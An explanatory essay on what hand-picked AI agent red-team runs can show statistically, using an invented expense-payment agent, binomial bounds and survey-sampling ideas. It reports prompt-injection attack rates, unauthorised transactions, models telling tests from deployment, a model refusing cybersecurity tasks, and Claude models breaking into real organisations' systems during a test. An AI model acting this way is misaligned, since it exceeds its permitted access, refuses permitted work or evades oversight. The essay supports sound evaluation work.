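# What a few hand-picked AI agent red-team runs can show, read as a sample or as a search

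## Agent runs, failure rates and the two readings

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Here the systems are AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command shell or an email account. Red-teamers often try an agent on only a dozen or so tasks that they picked by hand. If the agent fails one of twelve tasks, that result might be an estimate of how often it fails, or it might show only that it can fail. Which reading is right depends mostly on how the testers chose the twelve tasks.

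In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its employees' expense claims. The agent reads a claim in an email, opens the attached receipt, looks up where the money should go and sends the payment. Before the company relies on it, testers put together 12 tasks and run the agent once on each. Ten of the tasks have a misleading attachment, such as a receipt with somebody else's bank details, because the testers suspect the agent is weak there. The other two are ordinary claims. On one of the attachment tasks, the agent pays the wrong person. In a second version of the example, the only difference is that the agent gets all 12 tasks right. Of the claims the company actually receives, 2% have a misleading attachment.

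A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from the instruction until it stops, and its step-by-step record is called the transcript or trajectory. The scenario is the task plus everything around it: the mailbox, the receipt, the tools, the payment system. Testers can run the same scenario many times and get different results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so it may pass a task in one test and fail the same task in the next. By "agent" Anthropic means the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Test results apply to that combination, and a company that changes the software has a different agent.

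Testers should set the failure criterion, the rule for what counts as a failure, before they start. For the expense agent, a failure could be any payment to someone other than the employee who is owed the money. Anthropic describes a benchmark run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed under the benchmark's written rule, although its solution was better for the customer. Someone who writes the rule after reading the transcript could score such a run either way.

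### Why the results are sparse

Testing a chatbot requires only a prompt and an answer, but testing the expense agent requires a working mailbox, a payment system that moves no real money, and a way to reset both between runs. A run may take dozens of steps, and someone has to work out afterwards what happened.

That is harder than it sounds. *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft paper by Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), separates five things a grader could check: what the agent said, what it asked a tool to do, what the tool returned, what changed as a result, and whether the agent had the authority to change it. The expense agent may report that it has paid Maria, and the log may show a payment request and the reply "accepted", but the grader has to check the ledger to find out whether money moved. Even the ledger does not show whether the company owed Maria anything. Palia and colleagues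 expect that testers may need instrumented tools, snapshots of the system's state and some way to decide questions of permission, all specific to the product, to check all this automatically. People can do the grading instead. Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard but notes that they are expensive and slow, and often have to be experts.

There are also a great many possible runs to test. If only five different things could happen at each of the twenty steps of a run, there would be about 95 trillion possible runs, and a real mailbox has more variety than that. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the same problem for robots, cars and aircraft. A failure in these systems is a sequence of events over time, so testers have to search a combinatorially large space.

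A small test can still be useful. Anthropic recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. But this advice is for finding out whether a change made the agent better or worse. Estimating how often the agent will fail in use takes much more data.

### The sampling reading and the search reading

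On the sampling reading, the tested runs are draws from a population of runs, and the share that failed estimates the share that would fail in the whole population. People usually care about the population of runs in real use. An agent's deployment distribution is the mix of scenarios it meets in real use, with their frequencies. For the expense agent, that is 2% claims with misleading attachments and 98% other claims. A failure rate is the share of runs that fail in a particular mix of scenarios, so the expense agent has one failure rate on misleading attachments, another on ordinary claims and a third on the company's actual mail. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate of harm also depends on the model, how the testers try to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol, so the rate can change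 even if the model doesn't.

On the search reading, the testers looked where they expected trouble, and any trouble they found shows that it exists. The share of runs that failed doesn't estimate anything by itself, because more skilful testers would have got a higher share from the same agent. One failure in 12 runs means that there is at least one way to get the agent to pay the wrong person.

People use both readings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the search reading. After a workshop in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies, CSET (2025) wrote that the red-teaming of language models, as now practised, can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that it yields no quantifiable results about a model's risks. CSET also suggests measuring how far apart the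 prompts are that break through the guardrails of different versions of a model. That would help to compare versions but would not give a failure rate.

Developers, meanwhile, publish attack success rates, the percentage of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agent against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. With Claude Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment and adapted them. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for the later Opus 5. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2026) examines when such rates count as measurements.

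The percentages also measure different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that developers have reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. These counts can't be compared as if each were a number of independent runs. A "0%" reported without a denominator may also have been rounded down from a small nonzero rate.

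One recent document contains both readings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, includes a test quite close to the expense example. The model worked in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions that made mistakes easy. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, and 4.3% when the model had instructions on when to ask the user first. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 38.0% and 7.4%. OpenAI calls these tests intentionally adversarial, and it warns that the error rates of several other tests in the card do not represent ordinary use. Readers can still use the percentages to compare the two models on the same hard cases.

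To estimate a rate closer to actual use, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent and had the new model redo the last turn of each in a simulated environment. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%. This figure and the 6.8% measure different behaviour, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. But the 0.063% comes from an identifiable population of tasks, which OpenAI notes differ from those of outside customers.

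Palia and colleagues summarize the difference as "discovery is not prevalence". They say a claim about prevalence needs a target population, a sampling frame (the list or process from which the cases come), a model of how often users are exposed to the hazard, a denominator, and some treatment of cases that depend on one another. Twelve hand-picked runs have a denominator but usually lack the other four.

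### Three tasks for a test

Engineers who test autopilots and self-driving cars in simulation draw this distinction more formally. Corso and colleagues write x for the sequence of disturbances in one run, meaning everything the environment does to the system. They write f(x) for the resulting sequence of states, ψ for the safety property, and p(x) for how likely the disturbances are in real operation. For the expense agent, x would be the email, the attachment and the payment system's responses, and ψ would be the requirement that the money goes to the person who is owed it. Corso and colleagues use these symbols to define three tasks.

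- **Falsification**: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- **Most-likely failure analysis**: among all the x for which f(x) violates ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- **Failure probability estimation**: compute the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x comes from the distribution p(x).

The scheme assumes the system is fixed, so the same x always gives the same result. An agent can give different results for the same x, so it fits the scheme only if x includes the randomness inside the model.

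The search reading treats a test as falsification, which does not require p(x). The testers achieved this with their one failing run, without needing to know how common misleading receipts are. The sampling reading treats a test as failure probability estimation, which is impossible without p(x). Most-likely failure analysis also needs p(x), but it produces a single case. For the expense agent, that case could be something ordinary, such as two employees with the same surname.

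Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating the failure probability also gives the other two with little extra work, because the estimate produces a distribution of failures to pick from. The reverse isn't true, since a single failure carries no information about p(x). Moss and colleagues made their estimate for a neural network that detects runways, where a scenario consisted of two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. An engineer can write down a probability model for two numbers, but doing so for a company's incoming email is much harder.

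Programmers know the search reading best from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can try only a few, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so Dijkstra wanted every one of them to be right.

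This is a stricter demand than most people make of an expense agent. Someone who says that the agent fails on fewer than one expense claim in a thousand accepts that it sometimes fails. A large enough random sample can support that statement, although no sample of practical size could show that the agent never fails. Dijkstra's remark therefore rules out using tests to show that there are no failures, but a random sample of tests can still support a claim about the failure rate.

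### The arithmetic for random draws

Suppose each of the n runs is an independent random draw from the population of interest, with the same probability p of failing. Then the chance that no run fails is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of getting through 12 runs without a failure.

In the version with one failure, the observed share is 1/12, or 8.3%. The usual way to express how far p might be from this is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. It contains every value of p under which the result would not have been too surprising in either direction. The lower end is the p at which one or more failures in 12 would have a chance of only 2.5%:

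1 − (1 − p)^12 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.2%.

The upper end is the p at which one failure or none would have a chance of only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^12 + 12p(1 − p)^11 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 38%.

Even if the 12 runs were a random sample, the failure rate could be anywhere from about one claim in 500 to more than one in three.

In the version without a failure, the interval has only an upper end to calculate. Setting (1 − p)^12 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, 12 runs without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statistical software may print 26.5% for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains the discrepancy. An ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% on either side, but with zero events there is no lower side, so the interval labeled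 95% has 97.5% confidence.

For larger n, the rule of three is a shortcut. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This follows from the exact formula because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule known in medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Twelve runs are too few, and the rule gives 25% instead of the exact 22%. For the 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack, it gives 2.3%, assuming those scenarios were random draws.

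Solving the same formula for n gives the number of runs a tester needs. If no runs fail, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be p or lower.

| True failure rate p | Chance that 12 runs show no failure | Failure-free runs needed for a 95% upper bound of p |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 14 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

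Kaur gives the same figure of 299 runs for a harm rate of 1%. That is modest for a benchmark of short prompts, but it may exceed the whole testing budget for an agent if each run needs a fresh mailbox and a ledger check. A single failure during testing increases the number of runs needed.

Some statisticians are not satisfied with such bounds. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that when an event is possible but has not yet appeared in the data, the analyst should start with a prior, a probability distribution for p that expresses what was known before the test. They advise against supposedly neutral priors, which can disagree with one another. With no failures in 12 runs, a flat prior puts the 95% upper limit at about 21%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, puts it at about 15%. A tester who has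 seen similar agents fall for altered receipts has knowledge that belongs in the prior. But the prior only adds information about p, and the calculation still treats the 12 runs as random draws.

Kaur makes it a separate condition that a test's inputs represent the deployment distribution. Without that, even a large test can't predict what happens in use. The agent also has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models tell test settings from real deployment more often than they used to. If the expense agent's testers had drawn 12 claims at random from the company's mail, most likely none would have had a misleading attachment, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a thousand trillion. The testers had ten because they looked for them. What, if anything, are those 12 runs a random sample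 of?

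## Finding out how the runs were chosen

At best, the expense agent's 12 runs are a sample of what this team of testers tends to think up, and nobody has a list of that. What the runs can estimate depends on the selection rule, which is the procedure, written or unwritten, by which the testers chose, continued, stopped and reported runs. Asking five questions uncovers this rule. Their order matters because even a careful random sample from the wrong list supports estimates only about that list.

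| Question for the testers | Answer that permits an estimate | What is left otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| From what list of scenarios did the runs come? | One that covers the use in question, such as last month's claims | A rate for whatever the list covers, or no rate if there was no list |
| Did each scenario on the list have a known chance of selection? | Yes, because the testers drew at random | A share that describes only the tested runs |
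| Did earlier results steer later choices? | No | One adaptive search, which counts as one trial |
| When did testing stop? | After a number of runs fixed beforehand | A count that makes sense only together with the stopping rule |
| Did anyone drop, replace or repeat runs before reporting? | No, or the testers account for every run | A range, with the missing runs counted first as passes and then as failures |

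### The testers' mix and the real mix

From here on, f(x) is the chance that the agent fails in scenario x, and no longer the sequence of states in the falsification scheme. Let q(x) be the share of the test that the testers gave to scenario x, and p(x) its share of real use. On average, the share of tested runs that fail is Σ q(x)f(x). The failure rate in deployment is Σ p(x)f(x). The bias is the difference between them:

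Σ [q(x) − p(x)] f(x).

The bias is zero if the two mixes match, or if the agent fails equally often in every scenario. It is positive if the testers give extra weight to scenarios where the agent tends to fail, which is what red-teamers try to do. But testers also leave out scenarios they did not think of, and the bias can be negative if the agent often fails in those. The table gives invented failure probabilities for two expense agents that take the same test.

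| Kind of claim | Real mail, p(x) | Test, q(x) | f(x), agent A | f(x), agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading attachment | 2% | 83% | 10% | 1% |
| Employee shares a surname with a colleague | 5% | 0% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Anything else | 93% | 17% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Expected failure share in the test** | | | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| **Failure rate in real use** | | | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The test overstates agent A's failure rate by a factor of 28, understates agent B's by about half, and ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

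In the extreme case, an agent fails only in scenarios that make up almost all real use but that testers almost never try. Kaur therefore concludes that a clean result on the testers' mix puts no upper bound on the real rate, unless a further assumption links the two mixes. Kaur also measured how much the two mixes can differ by comparing two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write.

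The company knows that 2% of its claims have misleading attachments, so it can reweight the results to match. The agent failed on one of the ten claims with misleading attachments and on neither of the two ordinary ones, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.2%, instead of the raw 8.3%.

The reweighted estimate looks much better, but it rests almost entirely on the two runs with ordinary claims, which represent 98% of real use. With no failures in two runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary claims is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78%. If the one failure had happened on an ordinary claim instead, the reweighted estimate would have been 49%. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each run's weight, gives about 2.1 for the 12 runs. To bring the upper bound for ordinary claims down to 1%, the testers would need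 299 runs on randomly drawn ordinary claims without a failure.

Even the 10% for attachment claims is doubtful. Survey researchers call this kind of reweighting post-stratification. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains that post-stratification removes the bias if, within each group, a case's chance of getting into the sample is unrelated to its outcome. Testers deliberately break this condition when they forge the most convincing receipts they can. The effective size does not reveal the problem because it measures only the variance that unequal weights add, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, and ignores any selection bias left after weighting.

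### What auditors may project

Auditors have the same problem with invoices, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has written rules for it. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor may pick items because they are suspicious, unusual or prone to risk, or because they have a history of error. But this does not count as audit sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the whole population. The ten attachment claims are items of this kind.

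To project an error rate, an auditor needs a sample in which every item had a chance of selection. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, uses the term "statistical sampling" only for random selection evaluated with probability theory. It also permits samples chosen by judgement, provided that the auditor picks items typical of the population. PCAOB's *AS 2315* also accepts non-statistical samples. A tester who picked 12 everyday claims in good faith could rely on the same rule, though with no way to calculate a margin of error. The rule would not cover a tester who picked 12 suspected weak points, because those were not chosen as typical.

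A sample can miss cases because the list it was drawn from is incomplete. An auditor who samples recorded debts will never find the unrecorded ones, so the PCAOB requires a source that includes them, such as the payments the company made later. Similarly, a tester who samples the expense agent's payments will never find a claim that the agent ignored, and has to start from the incoming mail.

Lists of attacks have a similar weakness. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack success rate estimates something only relative to a stated distribution of attack goals, and the prompts testers use may not come from that distribution. The paper examines ten prompts that a well-known study had filed under political activities forbidden by OpenAI. It judges that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and arguably break it in seven. A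 high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Many tests choose their cases partly at random. Baker and colleagues describe a medical example, the Framingham Heart Study, which began around 1950. Its researchers picked Framingham, Massachusetts, largely because it was convenient, then drew some residents systematically from the town's census and added volunteers. The residents drawn systematically can represent Framingham, but extending the results to other Americans requires a separate justification.

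If testers pick one misleading receipt by hand and run the agent on it 50 times, they get a good estimate of how often the agent fails on that receipt. If they write a template for receipts with altered bank details and let a program fill in names and amounts at random, they get a failure rate for the receipts that program produces. Neither result estimates how often the agent would fail on the company's mail. IAASA applies an equivalent rule to auditors, who may project results from one stratum, or subgroup, only to the items in that stratum.

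Auditors also have a good way to combine targeted checks with sampling. They examine every item that is too important to leave to chance, sample the rest, and add up the results. Suppose the company receives 1,000 claims in a month, 20 of them with misleading attachments. The testers could run the agent on all 20 and on 60 of the other 980, drawn at random. If it fails on two of the 20 and none of the 60, they know of two failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among the other 980 is 4.9%, or about 48 more failures. In a PCAOB example that uses the same arithmetic, 60 items without an error give reasonable assurance that the error rate is below 5%.

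### Results that steer the test

Testers seldom plan every run in advance. They follow up what looks promising and drop what doesn't, which distorts the share of runs that fail even if the agent never changes.

Whether the results come out too high or too low depends on what the red-teamers adapt. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, studied experiments in which someone repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. In red-teaming, the options are scenarios and a reward is a failure by the agent. They proved that returning more often to options that have given high rewards makes each option's observed average too low. Stopping when the results are high, or reporting the option with the highest average, makes the observed average too high.

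The downward bias is the surprising one. Suppose the agent fails half the time in some scenario. A tester runs the scenario once, stops if the agent passes, and runs it once more if the agent fails. The recorded share of failures is 0 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the tester never reruns a scenario that starts with a pass.

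Stopping at the first failure has a larger effect. If the true failure rate is p, the expected share of failures in the observed runs is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), by the formula in Shin and colleagues. That is 4.7% for a true rate of 1% and 26% for a true rate of 10%. The stopping rule also changes the interval around a single result. The earlier interval for one failure in 12 runs, 0.2% to 38%, assumes that the testers planned 12 runs. If they had planned to stop at the first failure, and it came on run 12, the interval would be 0.2% to 28%. A reader who sees only "one failure in 12 runs" cannot tell which interval applies.

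Reporting the worst scenario is another source of bias. If an agent fails 10% of the time in each of ten scenarios, and a tester runs each scenario five times, there is a 57% chance that at least one scenario will show two or more failures, a failure rate of 40% or higher. If the tester reports that scenario's rate, it will usually be lower when someone repeats the runs.

### Missing and repeated runs

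When an agent crashes, times out or loses its connection to tools, someone has to decide what to do with the run. IAASA lets an auditor replace an item only when the audit procedure does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. If the procedure applies but the auditor cannot carry it out, because documents are lost, for instance, the item counts as an error. For tests of financial amounts, PCAOB has the auditor consider whether the conclusion would change if all the unexamined sample items were wrong.

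If two of the 12 runs in the clean version of the expense test had crashed, leaving them out would give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, based on zero failures in ten runs. Counting them as failures would give 44%, based on two in 12. A careful tester reports both. For some purposes, one choice is natural. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted time-outs as wrong answers because a user would also have been left without an answer. A crashed expense agent hasn't paid the wrong person, though, so the same choice doesn't automatically suit a safety test.

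Developers may also want to discard a failing run as a fluke. According to IAASA, auditors may call an error an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made them highly certain that the error does not represent the rest. Even then, they must consider the error's effect.

Unreported re-runs can distort results as much as deleted runs. If testers re-run every failure once and report only those that happen again, a scenario that fails 10% of the time will appear to fail 1% of the time. If they run each scenario three times and report a failure when any of the three fails, the reported rate will be 27%. Both procedures can be sensible, but they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that it is often impossible to undo such choices afterwards unless the testers logged every attempt.

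### What counts as one trial

The formulas for random draws assume n independent runs, and testers can easily overstate n. Suppose the ten misleading attachments were all versions of one forged receipt with different names and amounts. An agent that detected the first forgery would probably detect most of the others, so the testers would learn much less from ten passes than from ten passes on unrelated claims.

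The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs in each cluster of similar runs and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a cluster are. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of runs. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole cluster counts as one run. Kaur gives the example of ρ = 0.1, where clusters of ten have a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 have one of 3.4.

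For agents, ρ may be well above 0.1. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a pooled figure of 39% for repeated agent runs. With ρ = 0.39, ten versions of one receipt have a design effect of 4.5 and count as about 2.2 independent runs. These correlations come from repeats of identical tasks and measure task success, not safety failures. Versions with different details are probably less alike than exact repeats, so 2.2 may be too low, but ten is too high.

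Testers with a fixed budget should therefore try more scenarios before adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if tasks differ much more than repeats of one task do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Their paper also gives a simpler standard error that divides by the total number of runs. For repeated runs, that formula is right only if ρ is zero, so readers should not use it to put an interval around clustered results. Kaur also warns against putting the effective number of runs into the exact binomial interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, is better suited.

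The numerator and denominator also have to count the same thing, and Kaur found a published case where they may not. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the four cases were prompts. Four in 328 is therefore a usable rate per prompt, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from it, although responses are what users receive.

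Trials are hardest to count in an adaptive search. If a tester changes the forged receipt after every attempt, based on what the last one revealed, the attempts are neither independent nor alike. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial would mean starting again with a different tester or random seed and no knowledge of the first campaign. If a campaign finds nothing, how much that proves depends on how good the campaign is at finding failures that exist, which can't be determined by counting its attempts.

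### Modelling the testers' choices

An experienced red-teamer might object that this is too strict, because experts choose cases for good reasons and an analyst who understands those reasons should be able to correct for them. Survey researchers have argued about this for about a century. Baker and colleagues quote the statistician Leslie Kish, who pointed out that astronomy, physics and chemistry made their great advances without probability sampling. They accept estimates from non-random samples if an explicit model connects the sample to the population, but say the estimates are only as good as the model's assumptions. They rule out convenience samples without such a model.

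The record of these models is mixed. In the 1920s, Italian statisticians chose a set of districts whose averages matched the whole country on seven characteristics. Jerzy Neyman pointed out in 1934 that the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. George Gallup's quota sample, which included set numbers of different kinds of people, correctly predicted the US presidential election of 1936. The *Literary Digest* predicted the wrong winner from 2.3 million returned ballots. In 1948, Gallup and the two other leading pollsters used quotas, and all three predicted the wrong winner. Within the quotas, the interviewers had picked people who were somewhat richer and better educated than average.

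Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how little selection it takes to do this. For a population of N cases, of which n are in the sample, the error of the sample average is exactly

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome, not the clustering correlation it stood for earlier. If failing cases are more likely to be picked, ρ is positive and the sample overstates the failure rate. Suppose the agent would fail on 30 of the company's 10,000 claims, and testers picked 12 claims and saw one failure. The true rate is 0.3% and the observed rate is 8.3%, and a correlation of only 0.05 accounts for the whole difference. In data from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a survey and supporting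 Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Later pollsters have tried to remove such bias with sample matching, choosing respondents so that the sample resembles the electorate on known characteristics. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined one such poll of the 2024 US election and found that bias remained. The poll's errors in predicting Trump's vote were larger in states where it had more respondents.

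Comparisons may be more reliable than estimates of an overall rate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) examined a very large online survey about COVID-19 and concluded that such surveys can mislead about the overall vaccination rate and still reveal differences between groups. *Big data, big problems* (2021) says that Meng's correlation does not help to judge whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends and leaves out errors other than selection. For an agent, those errors would include grading mistakes. By analogy, running the same hand-picked cases on two versions of an agent can show which does better on those cases. Agents A and B show why that ranking may not carry over to real use.

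Red-teamers are less able than pollsters to model how their samples were selected. Pollsters can match their samples to a census and soon check their estimates against an election result. Few testers have a census of scenarios, and 12 runs are too few to check a model of how the testers chose them. However, if a tester sets the selection probabilities in advance and draws runs accordingly, importance sampling can correct for those probabilities exactly.

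The most an analyst can probably do with the expense test is state the assumption that ordinary claims are no more likely to fail than claims with misleading attachments. If that is true, and the ten attachment runs count as independent random draws from such claims, then one failure in ten gives a 95% upper bound of 39% for all mail. This bound is real but not very useful, and it would be wrong for an agent that mainly had trouble with shared surnames. The testers could check the assumption by running the agent on a random sample of ordinary claims, but then they would no longer need it.

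### Choosing which transcripts to read

Sometimes the runs already exist and researchers choose which transcripts to read. The UK AI Security Institute had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Its staff first read a selection of failed attempts from ten of the tasks and noticed that one model kept refusing the work. This was a search, so it could show that the model refused but not how often. The staff then used a program to check the length and contents of all the transcripts and found that the model had refused in about 30% of its attempts.

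A reviewer who reads only failed attempts also misses whatever went wrong in the successful ones. For example, an expense agent might pay the right person after looking through somebody else's mailbox. Automated checks can cover every transcript, but they find only the problems someone designed them to detect, and they make mistakes. The institute used another AI model to label messages in some of the transcripts and assumed the labels were accurate, though it noted that validating them would be better.

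The institute suggests that a future review could include a sampling procedure to bound how common a feature is. For one model's 710 transcripts, reviewers could read 60 drawn at random. If none contained the feature, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the transcripts do. They should spread the 60 over different tasks, because ten attempts at one task form a cluster. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 500, a random sample of 60 has about an 11% chance of including it. Reviewers who want to find such behaviour have to search for it, and they can then read a separate random sample to estimate the rates of more common problems.

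## What one failing run shows

A single run in which the expense agent pays the wrong person disproves any claim that it never does. It doesn't matter how the testers chose that run or how many others they tried first.

The run has to be a real counterexample, and it might not be. The agent's behaviour may not meet the failure criterion, for example if the agent only prepared the payment and left it for a manager to approve. The grader may be wrong, for example if the unfamiliar account is one that Maria opened last week. Or the scenario may be invalid. If the testers forgot to load the staff records, the agent had only the receipt to go on, and its mistake shows little about an agent that can look the employee up.

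Even a valid finding applies only to the model, software and scenario tested. It shows that f(x), the chance of failure, is above zero for one scenario x. This disproves the claim that the model never fails, but it may still fail only rarely. If x also occurs in real use, the failure rate in deployment is above zero too, but it could be one in ten or one in ten billion.

### Getting more out of the run

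Testers should read the transcript first, because it may disqualify the find. If it doesn't, it usually shows where the run went wrong. For example, the run might go wrong at step nine, where the expense agent has two account numbers, one from the staff records and one from the receipt. The agent writes that the employee must have changed banks, and it uses the number from the receipt. Its written reason is evidence about why it did this, but it may not be the real reason.

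The testers can then run the same scenario again from the start. If the agent pays the wrong person in 15 of 50 new runs, its failure rate in those runs is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. The testers leave the original run out of the count because they picked it for its result. If none of the 50 new runs fails, the original failure still happened, but the agent probably fails on this receipt less than 6% of the time.

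They can also copy the transcript up to step nine and let the agent continue from there. Perhaps it now pays the wrong person in 45 of 50 continuations, or 90%. Both rates can be right if the agent reaches this point in about a third of its runs, since a third of 90% is 30%. A rate measured from the middle of a run is conditional on everything that came before, so quoting 90% as the failure rate for this receipt would overstate it threefold. The 90% is still useful because it shows that the trouble lies in what the agent does after seeing two account numbers.

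To find the cause, the testers change one feature and leave the rest alone. If the receipt carries the note "please use my new account", they can delete the note and do another 50 runs. A drop in the failure rate from 30% to 4% would show that the note matters a lot. If changing the amount on the receipt makes no difference, the amount probably doesn't matter.

None of these numbers is the deployment failure rate, which also depends on how often such receipts arrive. Re-running the scenario can't measure that frequency. If one claim in 1,000 has a forged account number with a note like this, the scenario adds 30% × 0.1% = 0.03 percentage points to the deployment failure rate, or three wrong payments in 10,000 claims. That is a thousandth of the re-run rate. The total deployment failure rate is at least this high, because the agent may also fail in other scenarios.

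### Three incidents, read in July and again in September

In 2026, Anthropic revised its reading of a few striking runs after re-running them. It had searched old transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing an exercise to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

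Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) compared how three models responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also warned that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison, and that confidence would require more testing. But it listed the newest model's stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

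The research model did stop, so the existence claim was sound, but one run couldn't show whether it would usually stop. In September, Anthropic reported that its researchers had gone back to the point, more than 1,200 actions into the run, where the model had recognised a real company's name. They repeatedly let it continue from there for up to ten actions, and it backed off in 5.5% of these continuations. Anthropic now thinks the stop in the original run may have been lucky.

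In some re-runs, the researchers also changed the company's name and other details, and in others they wrote the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning.

| What the researchers changed | Continuations that backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Company details altered to look fictitious | 0% |
| Inserted thought that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Inserted neutral thought | 14% |
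| Inserted thought that the environment is real | 100% |

The model stopped reliably only when the researchers put the conclusion into its reasoning. The neutral thought is the fairer baseline for the other two insertions, because 14% is higher than 5.5% and inserting any text may change what the model does next.

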